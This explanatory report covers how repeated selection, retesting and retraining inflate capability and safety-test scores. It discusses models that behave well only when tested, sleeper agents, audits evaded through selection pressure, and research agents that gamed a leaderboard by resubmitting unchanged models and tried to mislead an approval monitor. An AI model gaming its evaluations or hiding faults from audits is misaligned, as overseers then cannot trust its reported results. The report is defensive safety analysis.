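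Lock-in is one possible reason the advantage in single decisions disappeared in whole runs. The replays had no lock-in because they used fresh items. In whole runs, the incumbent's inflated score may already have made it harder to replace, and a stricter rule would have made it harder still.

Missing an early improvement can also mean losing a large gain. On TREC, the first rewrites of a one-sentence prompt were often large improvements, but using McNemar's test led to only three promotions in 16 runs. This avoided every harmful promotion but gave up most of the available gain. On Banking77, where few rewrites helped, never promoting a rewrite was slightly better than the greedy rule.

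The other two rules also have weaknesses. Select-then-confirm had only eight items for each half. The prior-based rule did worst on GSM8K, where the pilot was a single run. Under that prior, first rewrites were very harmful and later ones only slightly harmful on average, so the rule was strict at the start and lenient afterwards. Nine of its 15 promotions on GSM8K lowered held-out accuracy.

These results don't contradict PACE's, because the studies measured different things. ZayxShawn mainly counted false promotions, in loops with either one huge improvement or none. Hu and Tang measured final accuracy in loops where improvements of various sizes arrived over several rounds. Hu and Tang also stored each prompt's answers in their whole runs, so those runs lacked the random sampling that caused so many promotions in PACE's second experiment. They never ran PACE over a whole run.

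A similar betting test adjusts its bet to the earlier items. In three exploratory runs on TREC with 64 items and the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it made three promotions in total, none of them harmful, and gained 16.0 points. The greedy rule made 13 promotions and gained 17.8 points, but its final selection score was 7.4 points too high, compared with 0.3 for the betting test. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the betting test made one promotion in three runs and gained 5.9 points, compared with 15.4 for the greedy rule. A strict sequential test seems to work well when one promotion can deliver most of the improvement, but badly when the test is too small to detect it.

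All of these comparisons used frozen models. The arithmetic of a single comparison also applies to trained checkpoints, but the best rule depends on how often training produces real improvements and how large they are. A developer can estimate both by scoring every checkpoint from a few pilot rounds on a large held-out set. Those scores also provide the μ and *s* for a Bayes threshold.

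## Repeated selection on safety tests

Developers who use a safety test to decide whether to keep a checkpoint usually apply a simple pass mark. Luck affects selection in the same way as before, but mistakes are harder to notice. If a checkpoint is promoted for a lucky mathematics score, someone who uses it for mathematics will eventually find that it performs worse than the score suggested. A checkpoint that wrongly passes a test for deception may be just as capable as one that deserved to pass, so users may never notice the mistake in everyday work. Developers also have a strong reason to try again after a failure, since otherwise they have nothing to release.

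### What a pass is worth

In *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, MacDermott (2025) imagines a developer with a long list of training ideas, only 10% of which produce an aligned model (one that behaves as its developers intend). An alignment test is right 90% of the time, for aligned and misaligned models alike.

Out of 1,000 models, 100 are aligned, and 90 of those pass. Of the 900 misaligned models, another 90 get a *false pass*. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned.

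Suppose the developer tests every model a second time and requires two passes. If the errors on the two tests are independent, 81 aligned and 9 misaligned models remain, so the chance that a passing model is aligned rises to 90%. If each model always gets the same result, all 180 that passed the first test pass again and the chance stays at 50%.

Retesting can also increase the number of misaligned models that pass. If a developer may run the test up to 20 times and needs only one pass, 88% of the misaligned models will pass, assuming the test's errors are independent across runs.

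| Procedure in MacDermott's scenario | Chance that an accepted model is aligned |
|---|---|
| One test | 50% |
| Two passes required, independent errors | 90% |
| Two passes required, same result every time | 50% |
| One pass in up to 20 tests, independent errors | 11% |

The 90% accuracy is a made-up figure, and real error rates are hard to measure. In one exercise at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, a human working with an automated auditing agent caught all three models that were overtly trying to sabotage the company's work, and flagged neither of two harmless ones. Three models are too few to establish a low miss rate, because a method that misses 63% of such models would still catch all three about 5% of the time. An auditor would have to catch 59 misaligned models without missing any to show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%. Models that hide their intentions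 would need a separate trial.

### Training new models until one passes

A developer whose model fails a safety test can train another model instead of retesting the first. Suppose a training method produces only misaligned models, and each has a 5% chance of falsely passing the test. In 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one false pass is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

The share of passing models that are misaligned depends on how many aligned models the developer produces, so it isn't necessarily 64%. In MacDermott's scenario, 18% of all models pass, so a developer who throws away each failure and tries another random idea needs 5.6 attempts on average. The first model to pass has a 50% chance of being aligned, regardless of how many attempts it took.

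That calculation assumes the share of aligned models is known to be 10%, but a long series of failures is evidence that the developer's ideas are worse than hoped. Suppose two cases are equally likely: either 20% of the ideas work or none do. The average is still 10%, and a model that passes on the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. If ten models fail and the eleventh passes, its chance of being aligned is only 19%, because the failures make it much more likely that none of the ideas work. A safety report that leaves out the failed attempts can therefore make a pass look far more convincing than it is.

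### Selecting with a test or training against it

MacDermott's main argument is that discarding models that fail a test is very different from training a model to pass it. In his scenario, every misaligned model that fails has almost the same weights as some misaligned models that pass. If the developer changes the training objective to penalize failure, a small change in the weights is enough to avoid the penalty. The model will probably pass, but its chance of being aligned stays at about 10%. Random retries don't make passing weaker evidence of alignment, because none of the models was trained to pass.

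His example is a donor who wants to give money to a French speaker. If the donor asks strangers to translate a sentence, the first to succeed probably speaks French. If the donor first puts up a poster with the sentence and the prize, anyone can look up the translation.

MacDermott acknowledges that retries in a real loop aren't fully random, because developers use earlier scores to choose what to try next. He thinks this is still much closer to random retries than to training on the test. A promotion loop that trains each challenger from the last winner is further from his scenario, because each challenger starts with the winner's undetected faults.

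A more basic objection is that real conditions may be much worse than 10% and 90%. If only 1% of models are aligned and they are just twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a pass raises the chance of alignment from 1% to 2%. MacDermott accepts this. His argument helps only when some of the ideas work and the test is reasonably good.

Training on the test can also be the better choice in some cases. Bayes' rule gives the odds of alignment after a pass as

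**odds after a pass = odds before × (pass rate of aligned models / pass rate of misaligned models)**

Training on the test usually lowers the last ratio, because misaligned models learn to pass, but it may also produce more aligned models. In the original scenario, the odds of alignment are 1 to 9 and the ratio is 9, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If training on the test lowered the ratio to 2 but raised the share of aligned models to 40%, that chance would be 57%. If training made the test useless and left the share at 10%, the chance would be 10%, the same as before the test.

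Which of these happens depends on the test and on when the developer uses it. Early in training, a model may be too weak to fake good behavior, so rewarding the behavior could shape what it learns. Later, the same reward may teach a capable model to hide its faults. Cost matters too, because few developers could afford to discard five or six large training runs for each one they keep. But a developer who trains on one test needs another that played no part in training to tell which of the two happened.

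Some methods select among a model's answers, rather than among checkpoints, and train the model on the best ones. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment in which a separate reward model, trained to rate answers, picked the highest-scoring ones for further training. The starting models had known faults, including emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad examples such as insecure code leads to broader misbehavior. The procedure reduced emergent misalignment in 15 of 20 runs, but systematically increased sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. This shows that selecting by a score can improve one kind of safety while damaging another, though the size of the effect can't be assumed to be the same when selecting whole checkpoints.

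### Rewinding and retraining

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) proposes a loop of this kind for early systems with roughly human-level skills. Developers audit the model at several points during fine-tuning, using many methods in parallel, such as adversarial prompting and inspecting the model's internal workings. If they find a warning sign, they look for the cause, rewind the training as far as necessary, change the training process and try again.

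The proposal warns that each pass through the loop applies some selection pressure against the audits. If a model finally passes after many attempts, the developers may have selected one that evades the audits while still being dangerous. Anthropic considers it plausible that the loop could run thousands of times without much harm if the developers had excellent versions of all the proposed methods. A handful of repetitions could be enough to select a dangerous model that evades the audits if they had only two or three methods and some bad luck.

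A simple calculation shows a similar contrast. Suppose each audit misses a misaligned model 20% of the time, independently of the others. With two audits, one misaligned model in 25 passes both, so there is an even chance of at least one false pass in 17 attempts. With six audits, about one in 15,600 passes them all, and the chance of a false pass is only 6% even after 1,000 attempts. As with other tiers, shared errors would raise these chances considerably.

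The arithmetic also assumes that each attempt is an independent draw. In the bumpers loop, developers change the training in response to what the audit found. If they fix the cause, such as a badly designed reward, the model should also improve in ways the audit doesn't measure. If they only train away the symptom, they are close to training against the test. Anthropic therefore recommends looking for the cause. It also suggests introducing new audits late in the process, and recommends that a separate team build deliberately misaligned models to see whether any can get past the whole set of audits.

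In an early example, partially trained versions of Claude 3.7 exploited loopholes in coding tasks to get undeserved rewards. Changes to the training reduced this behavior but didn't remove it.

### False passes that survive a retest

Repeating a test is useful only if luck caused the pass. Other causes need other remedies:

| Cause of the false pass | Result of repeating the same test | What could reveal the fault |
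|---|---|---|
| Lucky random answers | The model may fail | More runs, with the number fixed in advance |
| Scenarios that happen to suit the model | It passes again | New scenarios from the same source |
| A kind of fault that the test doesn't cover | It passes again | A different kind of test |
| The model behaves differently when tested | It passes again | Tests that it can't recognize, or monitoring in real use |

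*Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a fault that a test didn't cover. The researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code until it showed emergent misalignment, then tried to repair it with 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest answers. Misaligned answers almost disappeared on the standard test questions. When they added instructions that resembled the original coding data, the rate was ten times higher, though still only 0.41%.

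At that rate, whether a test finds a misaligned answer depends on both luck and the instructions it covers. A test with 200 answers would contain no misaligned answer 44% of the time even with the right instructions, and about 92% of the time without them. Running the standard test more times would eventually find a misaligned answer, but changing the instructions is far more efficient.

Some models behave well because they are being tested. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026) names this behavior after the software that made some cars run cleaner during emissions tests. It cites experiments in which "sleeper agents", models with implanted bad behavior, kept that behavior through later safety training. Training against examples of the deception could even make it harder to detect.

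According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a released checkpoint may show no visible trace of behavior that was detectable midway through training. Developers who keep and test earlier checkpoints may catch a problem before further training hides it.

Misalignment could build up over many rounds of correction. Suppose each round of training introduces one new fault on average, nine in ten faults are of kinds the audits can detect, and the developers remove every fault they detect. After 50 rounds, the model would pass every audit but still have about five undetected faults, unless later training happened to remove some. Selecting models for high safety scores would make the problem worse if some of the hidden faults raised the score.

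*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) studies this last possibility in a simulation. Each "model" is a list of beliefs, and each belief has a true value and a separate effect on an alignment test. Models with better test scores leave more copies in the next generation. A belief counts as deceptive if it improves the score but has negative true value. When test effects and true values were unrelated, deceptive beliefs were expected to make up 25% of the initial population, and they ended at 35%. When the two matched perfectly, there were no deceptive beliefs.

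In another version, Eicher drew 10% of the initial beliefs from a deceptive group, and deceptive beliefs made up 31.8% at the end. The final count also includes harmful beliefs from the other groups, so the real increase is smaller than the difference between the two percentages.

Changing the test questions to target common deceptive beliefs did not help by itself and slightly lowered the models' true value. Making the test a better measure of true value reduced the share of deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points. Combining both measures with random changes to the beliefs reduced it by 8.7 points. The simulation shows that selection on an imperfect test can favor hidden faults, but its beliefs are just pairs of numbers, so we can't use it to estimate how fast this would happen in trained models.

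It is therefore still unclear how well audits work on real models. In a 2026 post published by Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, the author was unsure whether current techniques alone would reliably catch a misaligned leading model about a year later.

### Automated researchers that resubmitted the same model

AI agents that run the selection loop may discover on their own that repeated attempts can raise their scores. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents built with Claude Opus 4.8 that tried to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, trained the model for about 30 minutes per method, and saw the scores on a shared leaderboard.

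The researchers flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%) for some form of cheating. In 26 of these (1.6% of all methods), the agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. One agent described this as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". The other cases involved training data that copied a benchmark's format, or attempts to mislead the program that approved new methods. Only one cheating attempt reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked well. None of the attempts was among the methods the researchers reported.

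A lucky rerun can still mislead the other agents, which use the leaderboard to decide what to build on. Averaging all the scores of an unchanged model would remove the incentive to rerun it in the hope of a lucky score.

The study had several safeguards:

- One monitor read each method's code before training and rejected any use of benchmark data. Another checked that the code matched a written description, which the agent could not change after seeing the results.
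- A hidden benchmark, which the operating system kept out of the agents' reach, tested whether the improvement extended to other data.
- A final audit used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios and questions another. No one chose a method on the basis of its Petri score.
- After each run, a monitor looked through the agents' actions and reasoning for cheating. Its rules, as Chen and colleagues describe them, explicitly included reporting the best of many seeds or evaluation runs.

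The true rate of cheating could be higher than 2.4%, because the last monitor can miss cases. The researchers note that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that honest selection also inflated the scores, because each winning method was the best of roughly 150. On four benchmarks with 200 questions each and 50% accuracy, picking the best of 150 equally good methods would inflate the average by about 4.7 points, or 9% of the remaining distance to a perfect score. The winning methods closed between 26% and 96% of that distance, so luck of this size can't explain the results, though it could account for a noticeable part of the smallest gain. The top method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures.

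The check for lost skills was weaker. It rejected a method only if the 95% interval around its score lay entirely below the original model's interval, which required a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points. All ten winning methods passed, even though their scores all fell on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and five fell by 9.5 to 12 points. Chance is unlikely to explain a drop in all ten, although some runs shared a base model. Any safety test that fails a model only on clear evidence of harm has the same weakness, because a smaller version of such a test is easier to pass.

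In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early checkpoint of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The best of more than 50 attempts closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72% for the released model. This experiment is much closer to real checkpoint selection than the ones with small models. But attempts were selected by their Petri scores, so Petri was no longer an independent check. The researchers did reject methods that made the model more likely to notice that it was being tested, which guards against one way of passing without improving.
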